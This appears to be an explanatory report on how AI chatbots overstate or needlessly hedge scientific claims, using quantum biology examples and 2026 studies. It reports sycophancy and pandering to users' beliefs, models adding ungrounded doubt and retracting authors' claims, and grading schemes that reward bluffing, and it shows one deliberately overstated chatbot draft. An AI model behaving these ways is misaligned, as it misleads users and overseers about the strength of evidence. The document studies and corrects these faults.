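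Rereading its own draft helps a model little if it can't also reread the sources. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports without documents, their scores against criteria written by experts rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points. When they had the evidence collected by the supporting and sceptical agents, the scores rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Those criteria cover the general quality of a report, so only part of the gain may come from better calibrated claims.

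### Overstatement already in the sources

A chatbot can also overstate a result by repeating the paper's own wording. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles in eight journals claimed their main result, separately for the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, the humanities and social sciences journals, the sections differed little.

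This matters because chatbots often cannot get past a journal's paywall and have to rely on the abstract. However, Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and he did not test whether chatbots that see only abstracts give more confident answers. Authors are also supposed to list their doubts in the discussion section, so a weaker claim there does not prove that the abstract is wrong. A chatbot that has read only the abstract should still describe a result no more firmly than the abstract does. If the answer depends on the full paper, the chatbot should say that it has not seen it.

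Reading the full text doesn't help if the text contradicts itself. Sung and Cheong (2026), in *Quantum biology*, review quantum effects in living things, including the radical pairs in birds' eyes. The two electrons in each pair start out entangled, but they write that the role of this entanglement in magnetic sensing "remains unproven". In the next paragraph, they call the same phenomenon "one of the most compelling examples of functional quantum entanglement in biology". A few paragraphs later, they state that entanglement gives organisms extraordinary senses.

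They treat photosynthesis similarly. They acknowledge a continuing debate about whether quantum coherence helps plants and bacteria move energy, then conclude that the studies establish coherence as a robust and advantageous feature. They also argue that sensitivity to a field as weak as the Earth's strongly suggests a quantum mechanism rather than a classical one. But magnetite, the main rival explanation for the birds' compass, would be a classical mechanism.

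A search tool may give a chatbot only the passage with "compelling", in which case the chatbot can quote a peer-reviewed source accurately and still mislead the reader. Words such as "compelling", "celebrated" and "remarkable" are a warning sign when no experiment is described beside them. When two passages in a source disagree, the chatbot should follow the one that explains what researchers measured. Here it could say that the reaction in Cry4a depends on electron spins, but that nobody has shown that entanglement helps a bird navigate.

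### Fringe papers and scientific vocabulary

Choosing poor sources can do more damage than summarising good ones poorly. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up two customised versions of ChatGPT, using GPT-5.1, and gave each ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside mainstream science. One set was about gravitational waves, and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains.

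Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the customised version averaged 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, the customised version replied that a deeper law explains it and that authors "across the literature" consistently take this view. The literature in question was ten papers with very different explanations, from the packing of spheres to knots in spacetime. These explanations can't all be right, but the answer presented them as confirming one another.

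Collins and colleagues had also told the customised versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to cite viXra. Their experiment therefore shows how easily someone can build a misleading chatbot, but not how much harm the papers would do without those instructions. A milder version of the problem could arise by accident if a user uploads only papers that favour their own theory, or searches for a phrase like "quantum healing" that sceptics seldom use. When an answer mentions "the literature" or "a growing body of research", a reviewer should find out which papers those are and whether any of them are critical.

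Vocabulary and famous names can make a claim seem credible too. People find an obscure statement more credible if they think a scientist said it, which psychologists call the *Einstein effect*. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed this in 2022 with 10,195 people in 24 countries, who read meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used a sample of 301 of those people, whose average credibility rating was 4.34 out of 7 for the physicist's statements and 3.69 for the spiritual leader's.

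Guan gave the same statements to six language models, and each answered both as itself and in the role of the human participants. In ten of these twelve tests, the models found the spiritual leader more credible than the scientist, and in the other two there was almost no difference. Guan then rewrote the statements in the language of physics, with equally empty lines such as "It is in quantizing that we are constrained". This time the models found the scientist more credible in ten of the twelve tests.

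The physics terms lowered the spiritual leader's ratings by between 0.40 and 4.60 points and raised the scientist's by at most 0.89, so their main effect was not to make the models believe nonsense. The models seem to have judged whether the vocabulary suited the speaker, and paid too little attention to whether the words meant anything. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might produce different results.

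In another of Guan's experiments, two villagers forecast a river's level. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The villagers then endorsed unrelated claims, such as that a summer fever came from the goat pens. On a scale from 0 to 100, five of the six models rated these claims 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them. A small increase might be reasonable, since a good forecaster may be a careful observer in general, but knowing about rivers is little evidence of knowing about fevers. Penrose's Nobel Prize is similarly little evidence for his theory of microtubules.

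A reviewer can test for both problems by deleting the names and replacing the technical terms with plain words. For example, "orchestrated collapse of entangled tubulin states" becomes "many protein molecules share a quantum state, which then ends". The plain version makes it easier to see that the phrase describes a proposal, not a result.

### The user's own theory

Someone who has spent years developing a theory of quantum consciousness is unlikely to ask a chatbot a neutral question about it. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far models adjust their answers to such users. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim but adding no new evidence. Two other models then estimated the probability *v* that each prompt implied and the probability *c* that each reply implied. For each claim, the researchers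 fitted the line

log-odds of *c* = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *v*.

The Pander Score is the average *β* multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the user's attitude has no effect on the model's expressed belief, and 100 if the model's expressed belief moves as far as the user's does.

Botas and colleagues scored conversations separately from tasks, such as writing a leaflet. They counted only the tasks in which the claim's truth clearly mattered. These are some of the scores from August 2026.

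| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose one user writes as if Orch OR were 20% likely to be true and another as if it were 80% likely. Their odds differ by a factor of 16. With a score of 28, the odds a model expresses to them would differ by a factor of 16^0.28, or about 2.2. With a score of 70, the factor would be about 7. So if the model's answer to the sceptic implied a probability of 3%, its answer to the believer would imply about 6% in conversation and 18% in a task. In the earlier example, a confirmed compass in birds had a Bayes factor of only 1.2, so the user's enthusiasm would have moved the model far more than a major discovery should.

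All 18 models in the study deferred more in tasks than in conversation. One prompt asked for text for a sign and included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, but Claude Fable 5 corrected it in the sign. Collins and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked several models to write up the supposed discovery of a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. The response to a request like "write the introduction to my paper on quantum consciousness" therefore needs more careful checking than the answer to a question about whether the theory is true.

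A low Pander Score does not show that a model's beliefs are accurate, because a model that never changed them would also score close to 0. The study covered only single exchanges in English, so it can't show what happens when a user keeps arguing.

Claims of authority may make a chatbot more likely to agree. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) tested ChatGPT on 200 diagnostic cases. ChatGPT's accuracy was 57.5% with a neutral prompt, 43.5% when the prompt contained a misleading cue and 28.5% when it contained an authoritative one. Gemini, Grok and Claude followed the same pattern. A chatbot may well also give way too easily to a user who claims to be a professor of neuroscience.

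### Warmth and other settings

A friendly manner can make a chatbot less willing to contradict people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real conversations to make them warmer while trying to keep their content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

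Warmth training raised the error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when users also stated a false belief and 11.9 when they expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, so a chatbot that had read only the abstract would probably overstate the typical effect. Three models that the researchers trained on colder versions of the same replies mostly did about as well as before, or better, so retraining itself is unlikely to have caused the harm.

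Ibrahim and colleagues tested fairly old models, including GPT-4o, on questions with known answers. The problem could be harder to notice on an open question, because a warm chatbot could please the user just by leaving out a limitation. An opening such as "What a brilliant insight!" is a reason to check the sentences after it more carefully.

Companies that build products on a model can also change its answers through a *system prompt*, background instructions that users normally don't see. When Ibrahim and colleagues used system prompts to ask three models for warmth, the effects were similar but weaker and less consistent. Still, the prompts raised one model's error rate by up to 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs.

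Guan found that a system prompt can also change how models judge supernatural claims, such as that spirits had sent the fever. With a neutral prompt, the six models' average ratings for such claims were between 0 and 7 out of 100. When the system prompt described them as lifelong residents of a village where everyone knows that spirits exist, the averages rose to between 26 and 63. The models may have just been playing the part, as instructed. But a wellness company could give its chatbot the role of a "quantum healer", and customers who couldn't see the prompt might take its replies as a fair account of the science.

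Developers should test the finished product, with its system prompt, as well as the underlying model. They could ask each question as a believer, as a sceptic and as someone with no opinion, and then as part of a writing task. The tone can reasonably vary, but every answer should give the same account of how strong the evidence is.

### Checking a paragraph on microtubules

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I have a theory that consciousness comes from quantum states in microtubules," and it drafts this reply:

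> Recent research strongly supports your theory. Microtubules sustain quantum states in the brain, and anaesthetics switch those states off. Stabilising microtubules delays loss of consciousness, as the quantum theory predicts. Together, these findings prove that consciousness depends on quantum processes. Researchers now agree, and the Nobel laureate Roger Penrose has identified the mechanism as the orchestrated collapse of entangled tubulin states. Doctors should consider microtubule-stabilising drugs for patients in a coma.

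Most of these sentences have some connection to a real experiment or theory, but each of them overstates it.

| Phrase | Question to ask | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| "strongly supports your theory" | Would the chatbot tell a sceptic the same thing? | It should not, because the evidence grade for the theory is *Unsupported*. |
| "sustain quantum states in the brain" | What did researchers test, and under what conditions? | They tested purified microtubules under ultraviolet light. |
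| "switch those states off" | Is the effect in the source as large as this? | Two anaesthetics shortened the distance that energy travelled. |
| "delays loss of consciousness" | Has a small study become a general rule? | The delay comes from one experiment on eight rats. |
| "just as the quantum theory predicts" | Is this a result or the authors' interpretation of it? | It is an interpretation, and a classical theory fits the result equally well. |
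| "Together, these findings prove" | Has anyone tested the combined claim? | The experiments with light involved no working neurons, and the rat experiment did not test for quantum states. |
| "across the literature now agree" | Which researchers, and where are the critics? | In the 2025 survey, 11% of respondents found quantum theories of consciousness promising. |
| "The Nobel laureate Roger Penrose has identified the mechanism" | What is left without the name and the technical terms? | What remains is a proposal that no experiment has confirmed. |
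| "Doctors should consider" | Does the evidence justify any advice? | An experiment on eight rats is no basis for treating patients. |

The reviewer should correct the experimental findings rather than delete them, because the user would otherwise not learn that researchers have done any relevant experiments. A better reply would be:

> Experiments have not yet shown that consciousness comes from quantum states in microtubules. When researchers shone ultraviolet light on purified microtubules, energy travelled further than the standard theory predicts, and two anaesthetics shortened the distance. In a separate experiment, eight rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules. That suggests microtubules may play a part in anaesthesia, but a theory without quantum states would explain the delay equally well. Your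 theory would need support from experiments on living neurons.

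## Checking an answer for needless doubt and dismissal

A draft that passes every check for overstatement can still mislead by being too cautious. It might include a doubt that the evidence does not raise, as in "Cry4a responds to magnetic fields in the test tube, although this does not establish that it is the only protein that does," when nobody had claimed that it was. It might also dismiss an open claim because of who cites it, for example by rejecting the xenon experiment because it is popular with believers in quantum consciousness. A reviewer has to look for both faults, partly because checking for overstatement can itself produce needless doubt.

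### Doubts that the evidence does not raise

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. The papers all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped write them. Each model received one paragraph at a time, with a note on where it came in the paper, and had to revise it to "hold up under peer review".

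Liao and colleagues call writing defensive if it weakens a claim or casts doubt on it without justification in the material the writer was given. They used another language model to count three kinds of *ungrounded qualification*: statements that the results do not show something, doubts that the source does not contain, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings". When the researchers planted sentences of known types, the model caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

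| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Authors' claims softened | Authors' claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
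| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The rate tripled between GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-astra, although both ran with high reasoning effort. GPT-6-astra added at least one ungrounded qualification to almost every paragraph that analysed results. It was also the only model that often retracted the authors' claims, meaning it said that a claim does not hold or that nobody has shown it.

Caution is partly excusable when a model sees only one paragraph, because it can't check the rest of the paper. Liao and colleagues therefore also gave the models a sheet listing a paper's methods and all its results, including the unfavourable ones, and asked them to write the paragraphs themselves. GPT-6-astra still added more ungrounded qualifications than any other model, with at least one in every discussion paragraph.

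### Requests that trigger needless doubt

The researchers then varied the request. These are the results for GPT-6-astra:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
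| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

Requests to polish the text added almost no doubt in any of the models. Any request to check the claims added doubt, even if it never mentioned a reviewer, and asking about a reviewer's likely concerns added the most. If GPT-6-astra's only aim had been to get the paper accepted, it would presumably have defended the paper just as heavily when asked to maximise its chances, but it defended it much less.

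Asking the model to match its claims to the evidence led to half as many retractions as asking it to be accurate, but just as many softened claims. Such instructions are still worth using because similar ones made research agents overstate less, but a reviewer should check the result for new doubts.

Repeated self-criticism is riskier. When models reviewed a paragraph and then revised it in response, three recent GPT versions retracted 11–25% of the authors' claims in the first round, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

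Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, tried to prevent defensive writing. When GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short business proposals into formal reports, it added 59 defensive statements. Telling it to avoid defensive writing cut the number to 7, but the reports then contained 51 unsupported facts, up from 2. Chang also gave the model a list of possible objections, with the probability that a reader would raise each one, and told it to ignore the unlikely ones. It still answered an objection that had only a 10% chance of being raised.

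Splitting the work among three agents worked better. The first listed possible objections, the second kept those an ordinary reader would probably raise, and the third wrote the report without seeing the discarded ones. The reports contained 2 defensive statements and no unsupported facts, and they kept 93% of the proposals' claims, up from 80%. A language model judged all these results, so people need to check them.

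Chang's filter would also need to change for science. Few readers would think to ask how many mice were in the xenon study, but the answer matters a great deal. The second agent should keep an objection if the evidence supports it, even if readers are unlikely to think of it.

### How much of the caution was justified

Some of GPT-6-astra's caution was an improvement. Two PhD students compared its treatment of 58 claims with the full papers, using the revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, of which both judged 13 warranted and only 1 unnecessary. (The counting software had marked 46 as retractions, so the retraction rates above may be too high.)

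GPT-6-astra was right to withdraw one paper's explanation that a method did better on some datasets because they were simpler. The paper had not separated the length of the texts from other differences between the datasets. In the case where doubt was unnecessary, the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", even though the paper's readability scores confirmed that one journal's summaries simplified research more than another's.

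The added qualifications were much less useful. The two students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Most of the redundant ones were true but gave a careful reader no new information. The 16 warranted ones show that a doubt can be right even when the writer has no evidence for it, so it is worth checking the full source before deleting a doubt.

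AI reviewers and human readers reacted differently to the extra caution. Two AI reviewers scored GPT-6-astra's revisions 1.22 points higher out of 10 when it had addressed a reviewer's concerns than when it had only polished the text. Deleting just the ungrounded qualifications from four models' revisions lowered the scores by an average of 0.82 points. Scores fell further when more words were deleted, so lost content may explain part of the drop.

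Four PhD students found the more cautious versions harder to read, rating them 5.05 out of 7 for ease, compared with 5.75 for the polished ones. They also thought the writers sounded less certain, at 3.38 out of 5 instead of 4.35. Sounding less certain isn't necessarily bad, because some of the original claims were overstated, and four readers are too few to represent readers in general. But a developer who used an AI reviewer to choose between two drafts about the robin's compass could easily end up with the one that was harder to read and no more accurate.

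### Answering a sceptical user

Doubt can also come from the user. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, with the user sounding neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon was looking for sycophancy, in the form of a retreat into false balance, but found none in replies to single messages about climate change. Instead, each model reacted differently to strong scepticism:

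- Llama-3.1-8B asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often.
- Qwen2.5-7B softened its tone but kept its position.
- Mistral-7B hardly reacted.

Mistral may have held steady because its internal activations barely reflected the user's doubt. A simple classifier could distinguish neutral users from strongly sceptical ones with 100% accuracy using Llama's or Qwen's activations, but with only 72% accuracy using Mistral's.

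The pattern changed over five increasingly sceptical messages. Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated facts less firmly, Qwen became less assertive overall, and Mistral became more assertive. The subject also made a difference in single replies to a sceptic, where Llama rebutted climate myths more strongly than usual but vaccine myths more weakly.

These models are small and dated, and the longer conversations covered only a few questions, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best chatbots behave. They do show why a developer should test several subjects and more than one message. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) describes a newer test in which 60 models faced four rounds of pressure from a user. Its designers decided in advance which position a model should keep and counted any departure from it as giving way.

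That rule is sensible when a user insists on something false, but it would work poorly for claims 4 to 6. If a chatbot responded to doubts about Cry4a as Llama did to doubts about climate change, it would tell a sceptic that Cry4a is definitely the birds' compass. A sceptic about weak-field effects can correctly point to an experiment on more than 100,000 flies that found none, and a sceptic about nuclear spin can correctly say that the evidence comes from one study.

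The chatbot should agree with them and keep its grades of *Weak*, which already take those problems into account. It should change a grade if the user brings new evidence or finds a flaw in the reasoning, but not because the user sounds unconvinced. It should also listen to arguments about settled science, though a good one is much less likely.

### What vindicated ideas can teach

People who object to dismissal often cite historical examples. Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* reports that geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for four decades, and that biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity for three. Similarly, Klaus Schulten told Yong (2010), in *How birds see magnetic fields*, that *Science* rejected his 1978 paper on the radical-pair compass with a note suggesting that a less bold scientist might have thrown the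 idea away.

Counting only such cases is misleading, because few people write about rejected ideas that stayed wrong. Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) quotes Carl Sagan's reply that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a physics blog post, overstates the opposite case. It says that lone geniuses essentially never overthrow an orthodoxy that ridiculed them, and offers Wegener as the only possible modern exception, though the blogger admits to knowing almost nothing about the history of Wegener's theory.

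Nobody has a complete count of rejected ideas, but two partial counts suggest that scepticism is usually justified. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes 101 articles in leading journals from 1979 to 1983 that promised a major medical application. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in randomised trials, 5 had a licence and 1 was in wide use. Journals had accepted these ideas, and rejected ones probably did no better. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that papers that one journal rejected and another published received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the second journal. Neither study measures whether the findings were true, since a correct finding can be useless or rarely cited.

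Asking what evidence critics had at the time is more informative. In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia tried to calculate how probable drift should have seemed in the early 1930s. They started with a probability of 5% and estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if drift had occurred and if it had not.

| Evidence | Probability if continents drift | Probability if they don't | Bayes factor |
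|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils and rocks from the wrong climate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Similar fossils on separate continents | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks across the Atlantic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Coastlines that fit together | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American data that fitted a rival model of the crust | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The factors multiply to 81, which raises the probability from 5% to 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject drift and was at least rational to pursue it.

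The second conclusion is much safer than the first. The calculation treats the fossils, climates and rocks as independent, and if one of the three repeated another, the result would fall to 32%. Many geologists also thought that sunken land bridges explained the fossils. The bridges were a poor explanation, but if someone at the time had given the fossils a 50% probability without drift, the result would have been 46%. Such numbers are also hard to choose fairly now that we know the continents move.

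Continental drift also faced a serious objection from physics. Wegener suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents along, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that those forces were far too weak. The philosophers Weber and Šešelja argue that accepted physics therefore gave scientists a positive reason to oppose the theory. Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, replies that social and cultural factors explain the theory's eventual acceptance better than its merits do. He points out that distinguished scientists still rejected drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, after Harry Hess had published an improved version. But his argument is about why scientists changed their minds, so their earlier doubts could still have been reasonable.

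Some critics' tone was harder to defend. *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of quotations from INCOIS, an Indian centre for ocean research, includes one critic's complaint that Wegener's approach ended in "auto-intoxication". Unlike Jeffreys's objection, this remark gave Wegener's supporters no problem to solve. Schulten got a more useful response when he lectured at Harvard and the chemist Dudley Herschbach asked where the light for the reaction would come from inside a bird. The question led Schulten to consider the eye, and biologists soon found that light strongly affected the birds' magnetic sense.

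Not knowing the mechanism is a weaker reason to doubt an effect that someone has measured. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward disinfect their hands, and Quartz reports that deaths among mothers fell from about 10% to 1%. Doctors rejected his findings partly because he couldn't explain them, but the drop was large and the precaution was easy, so they should at least have tried it.

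Language models may also give too much weight to a missing mechanism. Guan had models simulate survey participants who heard a trusted expert call the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". Confidence in scientific beliefs fell more in the models' responses than in those of the real participants. A chatbot that reacted this way might express doubt that birds sense magnetic fields just because nobody has found the sensor.

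### When to dismiss a claim

There are good arguments for firm dismissal. Scientists can't read everything, and Collins and colleagues describe knowing what not to read as an important professional skill that lets experts reject fringe work "without too much agonising". In medicine, a hopeful answer can harm patients if they try a useless treatment instead of one that works. Respectful Insolence (2017) notes that promoters of alternative medicine often compare themselves to Galileo and Semmelweis. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* warns that doubt can also be a political tool, citing attacks on the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

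AI models may already be too reluctant to reject ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 5,259 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but AI judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference. The judges were older models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current ones may be stricter. But a chatbot can hedge every sentence and still fail to reject any bad ideas, so telling it to be more open-minded would be the wrong way to fix needless doubt.

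None of this justifies calling an open claim false. A physicist can reasonably leave a paper unread to save time, but a chatbot asked about Orch OR can explain in two sentences why the theory is unsupported. In medicine, it can give a patient firm advice without settling the science. The advice "No trial has shown that quantum healing treats cancer, so do not use it in place of treatment that works" would still hold even if xenon's nuclear spin did alter anaesthesia. A chatbot should also be firm that smoking causes cancer, because the evidence is strong. Dismissing a claim too readily can also lead to deaths, as it did when critics rejected Semmelweis's case for handwashing.

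Dismissing a claim without giving a reason can also help its promoters. *The Galileo Gambit* discusses Didier Raoult, a French microbiologist who promoted hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and was later banned from practising medicine. His followers saw the ban as a witch hunt. A chatbot probably can't change that reaction by itself, but it can give the reason for its verdict, which is harder to mistake for persecution than "this is pseudoscience". It should reject a claim outright only when good tests contradict it, as they do astrology's predictions, and it should name those tests.

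### Name the evidence or delete the hedge

A hedge should reflect a specific reason for doubt, such as a small sample, a missing experiment, a conflicting result or a gap in the chatbot's own knowledge. If the writer checks the source and still can't name the reason, they should remove the hedge.

A chatbot can be courteous without making established facts sound doubtful. Hedges can be polite, which is one objection to removing them. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewards phrases such as "it seems" and "in some cases" because they make the other person less inclined to argue. But it gives no credit for "empty filler" that puts no real limit on a claim.

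A vague hedge is a poor warning that a model might be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the errors had no hedge. If a chatbot can't identify which isotopes the xenon experiment used, "I am not sure which isotopes they tested" is more helpful than a "may" attached to the result.

Peter Hore called the principle in the second example below "unquestionably genuine" in *Radical pair analysis overcomes hurdle in theory of how birds navigate* (2016).

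| Draft | What the hedge points to | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Birds may have a magnetic sense." | Nothing. Caged birds change direction when researchers turn the field. | "Birds have a magnetic sense." |
| "Radical-pair reactions appear to respond to magnetic fields." | Nothing. Chemists observe the response routinely. | Delete "appear to". |
| "Cry4a might be the compass, but more research is needed." | Nobody has disabled the protein in a migratory bird. | Name the missing experiment. |
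| "The xenon result should be interpreted with caution." | It comes from one study of 80 mice. | "The result comes from one study of 80 mice." |
| "The test-tube result does not show that Cry4a is the compass." | The experiment used purified protein and a field 600 times as strong as the Earth's. | Keep the sentence and add the reason, because many readers would assume otherwise. |
| "The test-tube result does not show that Cry4a is the only magnetic protein." | Nothing. Nobody said it was. | Delete the sentence. |

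## Training models to express the right degree of confidence

Checking every draft for overstatement and needless doubt is slow, so developers also try to train models to express the right degree of confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scoring therefore largely determines whether the model learns to admit uncertainty or to bluff.

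### Why the Brier score rewards candour

Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a model states a probability *q*. Under the Brier score, the model's penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false, so its average penalty is 0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*².

| Stated probability | Cost if true | Cost if false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
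| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The model pays least when it states 0.3. Calling the claim false costs more, and so does retreating to fifty-fifty. The same is true for any probability *p*, because the average cost works out as

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The *p*(1 − *p*) part, 0.21 in this case, comes from the uncertainty itself, so the model can't reduce it by stating a different probability. The (*q* − *p*)² part is the penalty for misstating the probability. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

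Small changes to the penalty can remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome instead of the squared difference, then for a claim with a 30% chance of being true, reporting 0.3 would incur an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 0 would incur only 0.30. A model trained this way would learn to report 0 for every claim with a probability below 50% and 1 for every claim above it.

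The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what actually happened, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use a cruder score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns an answer a 30% probability of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

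The 2025 paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* with each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points at 90%. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

A model can also meet the threshold by giving a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "sometime in autumn" instead of giving an exact birthday. With a threshold of 90%, a chatbot could say that birds have a magnetic compass but not that Cry4a is the sensor.

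OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining is a good response when the model doesn't know a simple fact, such as someone's birthday. But someone who asks about the Orch OR theory of consciousness wants to know how strong the evidence is, and "I don't know" would not tell them.

Human ratings can also reward bluffing. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the second model inherits this bias. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), raters also prefer answers that agree with them. A believer in quantum consciousness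 might therefore reward a credulous answer for both its confidence and its conclusion. Replacing people with AI graders does not necessarily help. The AI reviewers in the study of defensive writing gave higher scores to drafts with more needless doubt, so a chatbot trained on such scores could learn to hedge too much.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave an early demonstration that models can learn to state their confidence, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They gave GPT-3 about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, worked out how often it was right on each type, and trained it to state that percentage after its answer. They then tested it on different questions, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3 got 65% of these right, compared with 21% in training, so it needed to state higher confidence.

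It did this fairly well, with a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for always stating the single probability that worked best in training. But it did no better than the fixed probability on multiplication and division.

The training labels were so crude that GPT-3 could learn low confidence in "10 × 10 = 100" because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong. A developer who labelled scientific claims by topic would make a similar mistake, giving the same confidence to every claim in quantum biology, from the magnetic response of Cry4a to quantum states in microtubules.

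Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has four steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It analyses how uncertain it is and states a confidence *q*.
3. A program checks the answer against the known one.
4. The model receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it was right and −*q*² if it was wrong.

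The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports that probability, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model can't increase its expected reward by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

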